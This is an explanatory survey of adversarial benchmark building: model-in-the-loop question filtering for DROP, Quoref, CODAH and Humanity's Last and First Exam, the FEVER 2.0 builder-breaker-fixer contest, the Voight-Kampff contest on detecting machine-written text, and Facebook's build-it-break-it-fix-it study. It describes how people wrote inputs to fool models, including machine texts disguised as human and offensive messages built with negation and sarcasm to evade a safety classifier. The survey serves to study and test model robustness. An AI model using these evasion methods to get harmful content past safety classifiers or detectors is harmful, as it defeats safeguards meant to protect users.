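The quizbowl writers could submit a question even if the model had answered it correctly. In 2019, two overlapping teams from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities removed that option when collecting reading-comprehension questions from crowdworkers. They built a baseline model into the online form and kept it the same throughout the project. The worker read a passage, wrote a question and gave the answer, and the model immediately answered the question too. If the two answers matched, the worker could not submit the question.

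Other researchers filtered material after it was finished. *CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) describes SWAG, a 2018 set of multiple-choice sentence completions. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and SWAG's makers used other models to filter out the easy ones. No writer learns from such a rejection, whereas Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, wanted rejections to teach workers to avoid easy questions.

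### One question in three versions

In an invented example, a passage reads, "The first Harlow ferry, built in 1902, carried 40 passengers. Its 1911 replacement carried 65." A worker asks, "How many passengers did the first ferry carry?" A model that only matches words will find "first ferry" and "passengers" close together and return 40, so the form rejects the question. The filter is meant to remove such questions because a right answer shows little about whether the model understood the passage.

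The worker tries again with "How many more passengers did the replacement carry than the first ferry?" The answer is 25. A model that can only mark words in the passage cannot produce that number, so the form accepts the question.

But the worker could also have changed the original question to "What number of passengers did the first ferry carry?" Suppose that, by an accident of training, this model returns the last number in the passage whenever a question begins with "What number". It wrongly answers 65, so the form accepts the question, even though it is no harder than the one the form rejected and most other models would get it right. A worker who notices this flaw can fill a dataset with such questions.

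### DROP

DROP questions require counting, arithmetic or comparison. Dua and colleagues took about 7,000 passages from Wikipedia, favouring American football reports and history articles because these contain many numbers. Each worker earned $5 for reading five passages and writing at least 12 questions about them, which took up to half an hour. The instructions gave examples of five kinds of question: addition or subtraction, minimum or maximum, counting, selection, and comparison.

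The baseline was BiDAF, one of the systems that Jia and Liang had misled with distractor sentences. Better systems existed by 2019, but BiDAF was the easiest to run on a server. One passage reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, well above its high estimate of $12 million. When a worker asked how many more dollars it had sold for than the estimate, BiDAF found the right sentence but answered "$16.3 million" because it could not subtract.

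The project collected 96,567 questions for about $60,000. The researchers obtained at least two more answers from workers for every question in the development and test sets, and the workers marked 0.7 percent of these questions as invalid. Agreement between workers was good, with a kappa of 0.74.

### Quoref

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person or thing. For *Quoref*, Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted questions that a reader can answer only by working out which expressions corefer. One paragraph describes two Byzantine games, a board game called tavli and a form of polo called tzykanion, and later mentions that Emperor Basil I "excelled at it". A worker asked for the Byzantine name of the game Basil excelled at. To answer "tzykanion", a reader has to trace "it" back through several sentences to the right game.

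The instructions told workers to find phrases that referred to the same thing and write a question that connected them. Workers were to treat a question as too easy if the baseline, a small version of BERT trained on SQuAD, could answer it, but the instructions also warned that a wrong answer from the model did not make a question good. Dasigi and colleagues chose 21 workers in two rounds of selection and paid them $7 for ten questions, which took about 20 minutes. The dataset has 24,354 questions on 4,702 paragraphs.

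The researchers read 100 of the questions and found that 78 required coreference. One that did not was "Which city was bombed?" The paragraph says "the city was bombed" but names only one city, Bristol, so a system can answer just by recognising a city's name.

### The gaps at release

The table gives F1 scores on the test sets. The researchers estimated human performance by answering several hundred questions themselves.

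| | DROP | Quoref |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's design, retrained on the new questions | 27.5 (BiDAF) | 66.4 (BERT) |
| Best system at release | 47.0 (NAQANet) | 70.5 (XLNet) |
| People | 96.4 | 93.4 |

Much of the gap on DROP arises because BiDAF and BERT can only answer with a span of text from the passage, and for 45 percent of the training questions, no such span is the right answer. BERT had an F1 of 70.1 on development questions whose answer was a single span, but 14.8 on those whose answer was a number. Dua and colleagues built NAQANet by extending QANet, a standard reading network, to count up to nine and to add or subtract numbers found in the passage. This raised its score from 28.4 to 47.0.

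The filter therefore did not screen those 45 percent of questions for difficulty. BiDAF was bound to fail on them, so the form would have accepted any question of that kind, however easy. Their quality depended on the instructions and the workers.

On Quoref, the SQuAD-trained BERT would have scored zero, because the form rejected every question the model answered correctly. The same architecture scored 66.4 after training on Quoref. Dasigi and colleagues thought BERT might already have some ability to handle coreference that training on SQuAD had not brought out. But they also found signs of a shortcut. The answer was the first or most frequently mentioned entity in the paragraph for 51 percent of the questions the retrained BERT got right, but only 12 percent of those it got wrong.

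### What a score on filtered data measures

Every question that passes the filter is one that the baseline got wrong. If A is the baseline and B is another model, then

score of B = P(B is right, given that A is wrong)

This depends on how good B is and on how much its errors resemble A's. Suppose workers write 1,000 questions, A answers 800 correctly, and the filter keeps the other 200.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 | Right answers among the 200 kept | Score on the 200 kept |
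|---|---|---|---|
| A, the baseline | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| B, which shares most of A's errors | 80% | 80 | 40% |
| C, whose errors are unrelated to A's | 70% | 140 | 70% |

C performs worst of the three on the full set but best on the filtered one. The filter also widens the gap between models and people, because people rarely make the same mistakes as the models.

Dasigi and colleagues describe their baseline as poor at coreference but able to follow obvious cues in the wording. If it answers a question correctly, the wording has probably given the answer away, so rejecting the question loses little. A baseline that was good at coreference would have made workers discard the questions the project wanted. Dua and colleagues used their model mainly to train the workers.

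The scores suggest that retraining removes much of the filtering model's extra disadvantage. QANet beat BiDAF by about six points on SQuAD but by less than one on DROP, even though BiDAF was the model used to filter DROP's questions. XLNet beat BERT by only about four points on Quoref, less than its lead on other reading tests. If filtering had mainly selected questions that exploited quirks of BiDAF and BERT that survive retraining, both models should have fallen further behind.

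### CODAH: a reward instead of a requirement

For CODAH, Chen and colleagues rewarded writers for questions that a model got wrong, but also kept valid questions that it got right. Each question gives the start of a short scene and four possible continuations, only one of which agrees with common sense. In one, a man on a first date wants to break the ice. The right continuation is that he made a corny joke, and one of the wrong ones is that he threw the ice at the wall.

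Most of the writers were computer science students who knew how such models work. They saw how a BERT model trained on SWAG answered each question they wrote, and earned extra course credit if the model was wrong. They could earn the same credit again if a model still failed their question after training on other people's submissions. This second reward discourages tricks such as the one with "What number", because a model can learn to handle a trick from a few examples.

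Four of the researchers read all 4,149 submissions without seeing the model's answers and kept 2,801. They discarded duplicates, questions with grammatical errors, and those without a single clear answer.

A larger BERT trained only on SWAG got 41.3 percent of the questions right. Further training on CODAH questions raised its score to 69.5 percent, closing about half the gap to the human score of 95.3 percent. Some of the questions could be answered without the opening sentence. BERT scored 52.2 percent when it was given only the four continuations, where guessing would score 25. Chen and colleagues point out that this is partly legitimate, because common sense alone can rule out an absurd continuation, such as one in which a football player transforms into a fish.

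SWAG's filter soon became outdated. The dataset's wrong endings had been filtered against older models, and BERT scored higher on it than a human expert.

### Scores after 2019

Later systems did much better on these datasets. *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning* (2019) introduced a system designed for DROP only months after the dataset appeared. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) argues that high scores on Quoref do not necessarily show skill at coreference. For that paper, an annotator wrote a small set of questions with fewer shortcuts, and the best Quoref systems did considerably worse on them. The filter had removed the shortcuts that a SQuAD-trained BERT could use, but a model could still learn others from Quoref itself.

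We found no scores for 2026 models on DROP, Quoref or CODAH, and no date when a model first matched human performance on them. The gaps between human and model scores in the table are for systems many generations old.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Recent benchmarks filter questions in the same way, usually against several models at once. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 very difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts, with prizes of up to $5,000 each. Before submitting a question, the expert had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions were also tested on two more OpenAI models. Every model had to answer incorrectly, except that one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose among them,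 because models can fail questions that don't test advanced knowledge.

Phan and colleagues write that the low scores at release were partly by design.

| Model | Used as a filter? | Accuracy at release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (questions without images) | No | 8.5% |
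| o3-mini (questions without images) | No | 13.4% |

The filter models score above zero mainly because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The other models did only slightly better, so most of the questions cannot have depended on oddities of the filter models. Requiring several models to fail on each question helps prevent such dependence, because it excludes questions that trick only one of them.

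A strict filter also increases the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with a wrong reference answer, and the models correctly answer 80 percent of the other 970. The filter keeps the 194 sound questions that the models miss. It also keeps all 30 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 3 percent to 13 percent.

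Something like this probably happened with the exam. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In a later audit, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public answers, though not every disagreement means the answer was wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

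Scores have risen a lot since 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer among the strongest models, scores 46.9 percent without tools (Voss, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis now treats the exam as a legacy test and uses a version called HLE-Diamond (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that version, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

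*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a newer collection of mathematical questions with a looser filter, which accepted a question if at most three of five models solved it. Contributors were not supposed to submit questions that models failed only because of a trivial misreading, such as mistaking a variable named π for the number.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers tried each new question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it if any of the 20 answers was wrong.

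This filter is far weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If every model is right 97 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 percent. Models can therefore still score high on questions that pass the filter.

The researchers then wrote variants of each question, for example by renaming things or changing the layout of a picture, and kept only variants that at least one model had failed. Four people answered each original question, and the researchers dropped it, along with its variants, if fewer than three were right. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups of questions for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults. The final exam has 136 groups of four questions, 544 in all.

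Kelly and colleagues report ordinary accuracy and a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each. They estimate it from six tries per question. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right on five of six tries, its ordinary accuracy for the group is 23/24, or 96 percent. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those six tries leave out the wrong answer, so its strict score is 33 percent.

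| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Mistakes in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers. On questions without images, the nine best models had strict scores between 83 and 97 percent.

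The best models compare better with people than the exam's theme suggests. Individual people answered the original questions in the final set correctly 90.8 percent of the time, less often than GPT-6.2 Astra did on the whole exam. The strict score has no human equivalent because nobody measured how consistently people answer on repeated tries and variants.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the questions to expose weaknesses, so the scores do not measure reliability on everyday requests. Answers from some of the tested models also influenced the audit and which variants they dropped. However, 16 of the 18 models appeared after question collection ended, and they often failed on the same questions. On one question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models made errors, while the other three questions in its group caused few errors. A weakness this common is unlikely to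 be specific to the five models used to filter the questions.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is also offering $50,000 in prizes, through a three-week public hackathon, for tasks that leading models still get wrong.

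## FEVER 2.0: a fact-checking contest with a repair phase

The reading-comprehension projects paid people to write questions that a model got wrong, but nobody then repaired the model. In 2019, a fact-checking contest called FEVER 2.0 revived all three roles of the Maryland security contest, including the fixers, whom the 2017 language contest had left out. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues also changed the scoring so that breakers lost points for ungrammatical or wrongly labelled inputs, and they report the results in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (2019).

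### Checking a claim against Wikipedia

The FEVER dataset contains 185,445 claims, which people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or lacks enough information to settle it. If the answer is "supported" or "refuted", the system must also return the sentences that show this. For the claim "Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers", it should answer "refuted" and return the sentence that gives the producer's name as Shane Lee Lindstrom.

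Most systems search for relevant articles, pick out a few sentences, and then treat the problem as natural language inference, with the sentences as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

The main measure, the FEVER score, is the share of claims a system gets fully right. According to Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, the system must give the correct label and, unless that label is "not enough information", return sentences that include at least one complete set of evidence.

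Their example is the claim "Lily James has been on TV." The sentence in her Wikipedia article saying that she began her career in a British television series is enough to prove it. Another valid set of evidence has two sentences, one about her role in *Downton Abbey* and one saying that *Downton Abbey* is a television series. A system that correctly answers "supported" but returns only the sentence about her role scores zero on this claim.

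This rule makes lucky guesses less valuable, with one exception. A system can score on a "not enough information" claim without finding anything.

### The three phases

Builders submitted their systems as software packages that the organisers could run, so builders did not have to do the two runs required in 2017. The organisers also followed a 2017 suggestion by adding the breaking round to an existing contest. The four best systems from the first FEVER contest in 2018 took part, along with the organisers' simple baseline and three new entries.

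In the second phase, each breaker could submit up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three labels. The organisers hosted all eight systems on a server. Twice a day, a breaker could send in 50 trial claims and see how every system scored, which the 2017 breakers could not do.

In *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, Kim and Allan (2019) tested five claims on seven of the systems. One was the false claim "Barack Obama is the first USA president to be born in America". The systems got 14 of the 35 labels right, but only one of those 14 answers also included the evidence that Kim and Allan had listed. Most of the claims may have had other valid evidence, so the true result could be somewhat better.

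The organisers checked every submitted claim by hand. They gave half to the fixers, who could be the original builders or new teams, and kept the other half for the final test.

### Potency and resilience

A breaker's score is its potency:

potency(a) = cₐ × (1/|S|) × Σₛ (1 − f(s, a))

Here a is the breaker, S is the set of systems, and f(s, a) is the FEVER score of system s on that breaker's claims. The correctness rate cₐ is the share of the breaker's claims that the checkers found grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules. If every system fails on every claim but half of the claims are faulty, the breaker's potency is 50 percent. The 2017 formula instead weighted breaks by the strength of the system and did not account for faulty inputs.

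Potency measures how far systems fall below a perfect score, not how far they fall below their usual score. The eight systems averaged 58.3 percent on ordinary FEVER claims, so a set of similar claims, all correct, would have a potency of about 42 percent.

A builder's score is its resilience, an average of its FEVER scores on the breakers' claims, weighted by correctness:

resilience(s) = Σₐ cₐ × f(s, a) / Σₐ cₐ

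Suppose a system scores 30 percent against a breaker whose claims are 90 percent correct, and 60 percent against one whose claims are 50 percent correct. Its resilience is (0.9 × 30 + 0.5 × 60) / 1.4, or about 41 percent, compared with a plain average of 45 percent. Builders therefore gain more from doing well on the more careful breakers' claims.

The scoring does not account for how many claims each breaker submitted. The final test included 79 claims from one team and 501 from another, with similar correctness rates, so each claim in the smaller set counted more than six times as much as one in the larger set.

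### How correctness decided the ranking

Three teams qualified as breakers, and the organisers added their own set of claims, made by applying handwritten rules to existing claims. The claim counts come from *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020). The last column is potency divided by correctness rate, calculated from the published table.

| Breaker | Claims in the final test | Correctness rate | Potency | Average loss before weighting |
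|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 84.8% | 66.8% | 78.8% |
| CUNLP | 501 | 81.4% | 55.8% | 68.5% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 64.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 82.3% | 49.7% | 60.3% |

Kim and Allan's team, NbAuzDrLqg, would have narrowly beaten TMLab on raw damage alone, but it came third among the qualifying teams because the checkers rejected more than a third of its claims. It would have needed a correctness rate of about 84 percent to win. The two teams' papers confirm the calculated losses. Hidey and colleagues give TMLab's loss as 79.97 percent, which would put TMLab ahead, but that figure is inconsistent with TMLab's published potency.

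The raw figures also seem to include the rejected claims. Eight systems and 102 claims make 816 predictions, and 650 failures would give the 79.66 percent that Kim and Allan report. No whole number of failures on the 66 accepted claims would give that percentage. Thorne and Vlachos had planned to leave rejected claims out of the average. If rejected claims were included, a system that gave the true answer to a mislabelled claim was counted as failing, so some of the raw failures may have come from the breakers' own mistakes.

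Many of NbAuzDrLqg's rejected claims were of one type. For example, according to Wikipedia, Arnold Droz-Farny stated a theorem in 1899, but it is not clear whether he had a proof. Kim and Allan wrote the claim that he proved it in 1899 and labelled it "not enough information". The checkers rejected 17 of the 20 claims of this type in the final test, mostly because they disagreed with the label. Another example in the paper is the claim that nobody has been executed in the Republic of Ireland since 1960. Kim and Allan labelled it "refuted", but according to their evidence the last execution was in 1954, which supports the claim.

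A fourth team, Papelo, submitted only "not enough information" claims. Its submission had a potency of 64.8 percent but did not qualify because the rules required a balanced set.

### How the breakers wrote their claims

TMLab, a group at Samsung's research institute in Poland, adapted the language model GPT-2 to write claims that mixed facts from two linked Wikipedia articles. One output places the Polish city of Bydgoszcz in Portugal (Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka, 2019). Two linguists labelled each claim independently and agreed on only 58.5 percent of them. Of the model's claims, 72.6 percent were refuted and only 4.3 percent were supported. To balance the set, the team wrote 51 of its 155 claims by hand, using tricks such as double negation and words with several meanings.

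CUNLP, a team at Columbia University, submitted about 1,000 claims, some written by hand and others generated by a program. Many required a system to combine facts from several articles or reason about dates. Another team, NbAuzDrLqg, submitted 203 claims. The organisers describe them as mostly manual, but 100 came from a template for comparing the areas of places.

The table shows the eight systems' average results on the main types, counting only claims that the checkers accepted.

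| Type | Example | Claims | Right label | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | A film "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon" | 130 | 51.6% | 31.5% |
| Multi-hop with dates | A territory's first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state" | 24 | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Date arithmetic | "in 2001" becomes "4 years before 2005" | 94 | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| Two claims joined | "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author" | 50 | 42.5% | 38.3% |
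| Word replacement | "created" becomes "established" | 71 | 29.1% | 28.9% |
| Subset reasoning | "The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh" | 38 | 16.1% | 0% |
| Machine-written | Bydgoszcz as "a medium-sized city in Portugal" | 44 | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| Paraphrase | A theory of everything "still remains a challenge" | 9 | 43.1% | 0% |

Multi-hop claims require facts from more than one article. To check the claim about the film, a system has to identify the director, open his article, and look for his nationality and other work. On multi-hop claims, about four in ten correct labels received no points because the systems' evidence was incomplete or wrong.

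The two zeros probably have different causes. For the paraphrases, TMLab rewrote Wikipedia sentences using phrases from unrelated articles. The systems often chose the right label, but none found the right sentences, apparently because the new wording misled the search.

Checking a subset claim takes three sentences of evidence. For example, Nerva is in the province of Huelva, Huelva covers 10,148 square kilometres, and Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252. Since Nerva is part of Huelva, it must be smaller than Madhya Pradesh. But the claim doesn't mention Huelva, so a system that searches only for the names in the claim won't find the province's area. The systems also got fewer labels right than they would have by guessing. Kim and Allan had expected them to answer "not enough information", which would explain this.

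These percentages are based on few claims. If a system fails on all nine paraphrases, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true success rate is still about 28 percent. If it fails on all 38 subset claims, the limit is about 8 percent, but those claims all came from one template, so they test only one pattern of reasoning. The 24 multi-hop claims with dates are also too few to compare systems.

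### The most resilient system had a low ordinary score

| System | Ordinary FEVER score | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.4% | 37.3% |
| UCLMR | 62.5% | 35.8% |
| DOMLIN (new) | 68.5% | 35.8% |
| CUNLP (new) | 67.1% | 32.9% |
| UNC | 64.2% | 30.5% |
| Athene | 61.6% | 25.4% |
| GPLSI (new) | 58.1% | 19.6% |
| Organisers' baseline | 27.5% | 11.1% |

Every system did much worse on the breakers' claims, and the average score fell from 58.3 to 28.5 percent. Papelo was the most resilient, although it had the lowest ordinary score of the seven teams' systems.

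Papelo's system may have benefited from the rule that "not enough information" needs no evidence. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, a separate comparison of attack methods, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues noticed that the system mostly gave this answer on altered claims. Hidey and colleagues add that it was designed only for claims that a single piece of evidence can settle. When a claim needed two articles, the system might find nothing suitable and answer "not enough information", which would be right for about a third of the claims in a balanced set.

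A program that always gave that answer would have had a resilience of about 33 percent. That is roughly level with CUNLP's original system, better than UNC, Athene, GPLSI and the baseline, and only about four points below Papelo. A high resilience therefore did not necessarily mean that a system understood the breakers' claims.

### The only repair

CUNLP was the only team to submit a repaired system. Its FEVER score on ordinary claims rose from 67.08 to 68.80 percent, and its resilience rose from 32.92 to 36.61 percent. Kim and Allan describe this as a jump from 32.92 to 68.80, which compares resilience before the repair with the FEVER score after it. Even after the repair, the system was slightly less resilient than Papelo's unrepaired one.

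Hidey and colleagues, the CUNLP team, changed the system's design and trained the new version on the original FEVER data, rather than training the old one on examples of its failures. They added a network that ranks candidate articles before the system picks sentences. They also made the system predict a label after each sentence it selects, so that later evidence can change the answer. For example, to answer "refuted" to the claim that Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya, the system needs both a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and a sentence connecting him to Michelle.

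The program handles dates with explicit rules. For example, to check the claim that the Latvian Soviet republic belonged to the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009", it adds 3 to 2009 and compares the result with 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved.

The effect varied widely between types of claim. These are FEVER scores on the half of CUNLP's own claims that the organisers had released:

| Type | Before | After |
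|---|---|---|
| Two claims joined | 17.0% | 40.7% |
| Added detail that Wikipedia can't confirm | 48.0% | 80.0% |
| Date arithmetic | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Ambiguous names | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Word replacement | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Multi-hop | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| Multi-hop with dates | 0% | 0% |

On multi-hop claims, the new system found the necessary evidence 45 percent of the time, up from 29, but chose the right label 34 percent of the time, down from 56. Hidey and colleagues suspected that it had learned a bias towards certain labels instead of the relation between claim and evidence. For one claim involving dates, it found the articles about the hockey player Bobby Orr and the 1976 Canada Cup but failed to infer that someone born in 1948 was born before the tournament began.

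This single entry is weak evidence about how well repair works in general. CUNLP knew what kinds of claims it had written, and its own claims carried about 26 percent of the weight in the resilience score. A 14-point gain on those claims alone would account for the entire improvement. The published results don't show how much the system improved on each of the other breakers' claims.

The team also changed several parts of the system at once. Without the date rules and the article ranking, the repaired system's score on all the breakers' released claims fell from 43.4 to 39.9 percent, still above the original system's 36.2. About half of the gain came from other changes, which may have improved its fact checking in general. To learn what the breakers' claims contributed, the organisers would have needed several teams to repair their systems using the claims and others to put in the same effort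 without them.

The most recent scores found on the breakers' claims are from Hidey and colleagues (2020), too old to indicate how current models would perform. The FEVER workshop's more recent AVeriTeC contests use a different task, in which systems look for evidence on the web instead of in a fixed copy of Wikipedia (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*).

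### Builders and breakers in the detection of AI writing

The format returned in 2024, without the fixer role, in a contest on detecting machine-written text called Voight-Kampff, after the test for artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. PAN and ELOQUENT, two groups that organise language-technology contests, run it together. Builders submit detectors through PAN, and breakers submit machine-written texts meant to pass as human through ELOQUENT.

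*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition. The organisers had ChatGPT summarise texts written by people, such as an encyclopedia article on Malaysia. Breakers then used language models to write new texts of about 500 words from the summaries. Each detector received one human and one machine text and had to identify the human one. Builders submitted 30 detectors, but only three teams entered as breakers, and none of their models consistently fooled the better detectors.

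The 2025 edition was harder because detectors had to judge each text by itself. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* that 24 teams submitted detectors, but only five of the 49 teams registered as breakers submitted anything. On average, the detectors mistook 62.5 percent of the texts in the most successful breaker's set for human writing. They also mistook about 15 percent of the human texts for machine writing, with the errors concentrated on two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to large language models. The best detector missed only 1.8 percent of machine texts on average across all the organisers' test sets.

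Labelling is easier in the 2025 contest than in FEVER 2.0 because the organisers know which texts a machine wrote, so a breaker can't win by submitting a mislabelled text. But a correctly labelled text can still be a poor test. When the organisers tried an automatic paraphrasing program, many detectors missed its output, but that output often contained long strings of repeated punctuation. A detector that misses such text has made an error, but the text would not fool a human reader. Organisers therefore need to check the quality of the texts as well as count how many the detectors miss.

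According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the contest kept the builder-breaker format for a third year. The organisers instructed language models to imitate particular human authors and promised builders "surprises" in the test data, such as new models or unknown disguises. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), whose entries took the top five places among the breakers, found in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* that detectors retrained on the previous year's successful tricks caught those tricks but missed some new kinds of disguise.

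## Build it, break it, fix it for offensive language in dialogue

Another 2019 study, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, repeated the repair phase several times and, unlike FEVER 2.0, included a comparison group. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. They retrained the classifier on those messages, then had workers attack the new version.

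Dinan et al. (2019) were worried about people who deliberately abuse forums and chatbots. For example, users manipulated the chatbot Tay into producing offensive language, and its developers then shut it down.

### The classifier and the game

The original classifier was a BERT model trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. About 10 percent of the comments were offensive. The classifier had an F1 of 83.4 on the offensive class. All scores below use the same measure unless stated otherwise.

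A message counted as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone one had just met online. Dinan and colleagues chose this wording to avoid imposing a detailed definition of their own. In each session a worker could earn up to five points, one for each message that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Workers had two tries per point and saw the classifier's label after each. The points did not affect their pay. Half the time the form included a suggested topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to make the messages more varied.

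The first round collected 1,000 messages that fooled the original classifier. The researchers then trained a new version on the Wikipedia comments and these messages. In the second round, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the new one. The third round worked the same way with the next version, bringing the total to 3,000 messages.

A comparison group also wrote 3,000 offensive messages, following the same instructions but with no classifier to beat.

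To train and test a classifier, the researchers also needed safe messages, which they took from ConvAI2, a collection of conversations in which pairs of people get to know each other. They used only lines that two workers had independently judged safe. Each dataset had nine safe lines for every offensive message. Dinan and colleagues call the offensive messages clearly offensive but describe no similar check on them, so each label came only from the person who wrote the message.

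### How the two groups' messages differed

Annotators read 100 messages from the comparison group and 100 first-round breaks without knowing which was which.

| Feature | Comparison group | First-round breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

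Bullying was also less common among the breaks than among the comparison messages (28 percent versus 60 percent), while messages aimed at a protected group were more common (25 percent versus 16 percent).

With only 100 messages per group, chance could easily explain the differences in figurative language, world knowledge and sarcasm. The evidence on profanity and negation is better because a program also counted certain words in all the messages. Profanity appeared in 18.2 percent of the comparison messages and in 2.6, 1.5 and 1.2 percent of the breaks from the three rounds. The word "not" appeared in 2.8 percent of the comparison messages and in 5.8, 5.5 and 9.8 percent of the breaks.

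Part of this contrast comes from how the breaks were selected. A message that the classifier caught because of an obscenity never became a break, so the breaks would contain little profanity even if workers had written exactly as the comparison group did. A fairer comparison would have used only the comparison messages that the classifier missed. There were plenty of these, since it missed 42 percent of those in the test data. The people who wrote those messages were not trying to fool the classifier. Workers who were trying to fool it got 74 percent of their first-round messages past it, which suggests that they adapted their writing.

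### Breaking became harder

| Round | Share of messages that fooled the classifiers | Average points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 2.56 |
| 3 | 18.3% | 1.60 |

The two columns are consistent. If a message succeeds with probability p, the chance of earning a point in two tries is 1 − (1 − p)². With p at 18.3 percent, that is 33 percent, or about 1.7 points out of five.

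Having to fool the original classifier as well made little difference in the later rounds, because less than 1 percent of the messages were caught only by that classifier.

We would expect attacks to succeed less often if the repairs worked. But they would also succeed less often if the classifier flagged more messages of every kind, so its scores on safe messages matter too.

### Scores after retraining

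The table compares the original classifier with two retrained ones. Each of these was trained on the Wikipedia comments plus the training share of its own set of 3,000 new offensive messages. The two sets are the same size but contain different kinds of messages.

| Test messages | Original | Retrained on comparison messages | Retrained on breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
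| Comparison group | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Breaks, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Breaks, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Breaks, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Breaks, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The zeros result from the design, because every break had to fool the original classifier. The last two columns are more useful to compare. Each retrained classifier did best on the kind of message it had learned from, but the one trained on breaks scored only about 4 points below the other on the comparison group's messages, while the other scored 26 points below it on the breaks. More ordinary insults would therefore have been a poor substitute for breaks.

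The final classifier still caught only half of the 100 third-round breaks in the test data, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 40 to 60 percent.

The final version's score of 67.6 also measures only how well it handles old attacks, because all of the test messages were written to fool earlier versions. No workers attacked the final version with single messages. The version before it had scored 79.0 and 64.4 on test messages from the two rounds it had trained on, yet workers still got 18 percent of their new messages past it.

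The repair made the classifier flag more harmless messages. Based on the published precision and recall, the original classifier wrongly flagged about 37 of the 2,700 friendly lines in the comparison group's test, while the one trained on breaks flagged about 82 and the one trained on comparison messages about 26. On Wikipedia comments, false alarms rose from about 14 to 35 for every 100 offensive comments.

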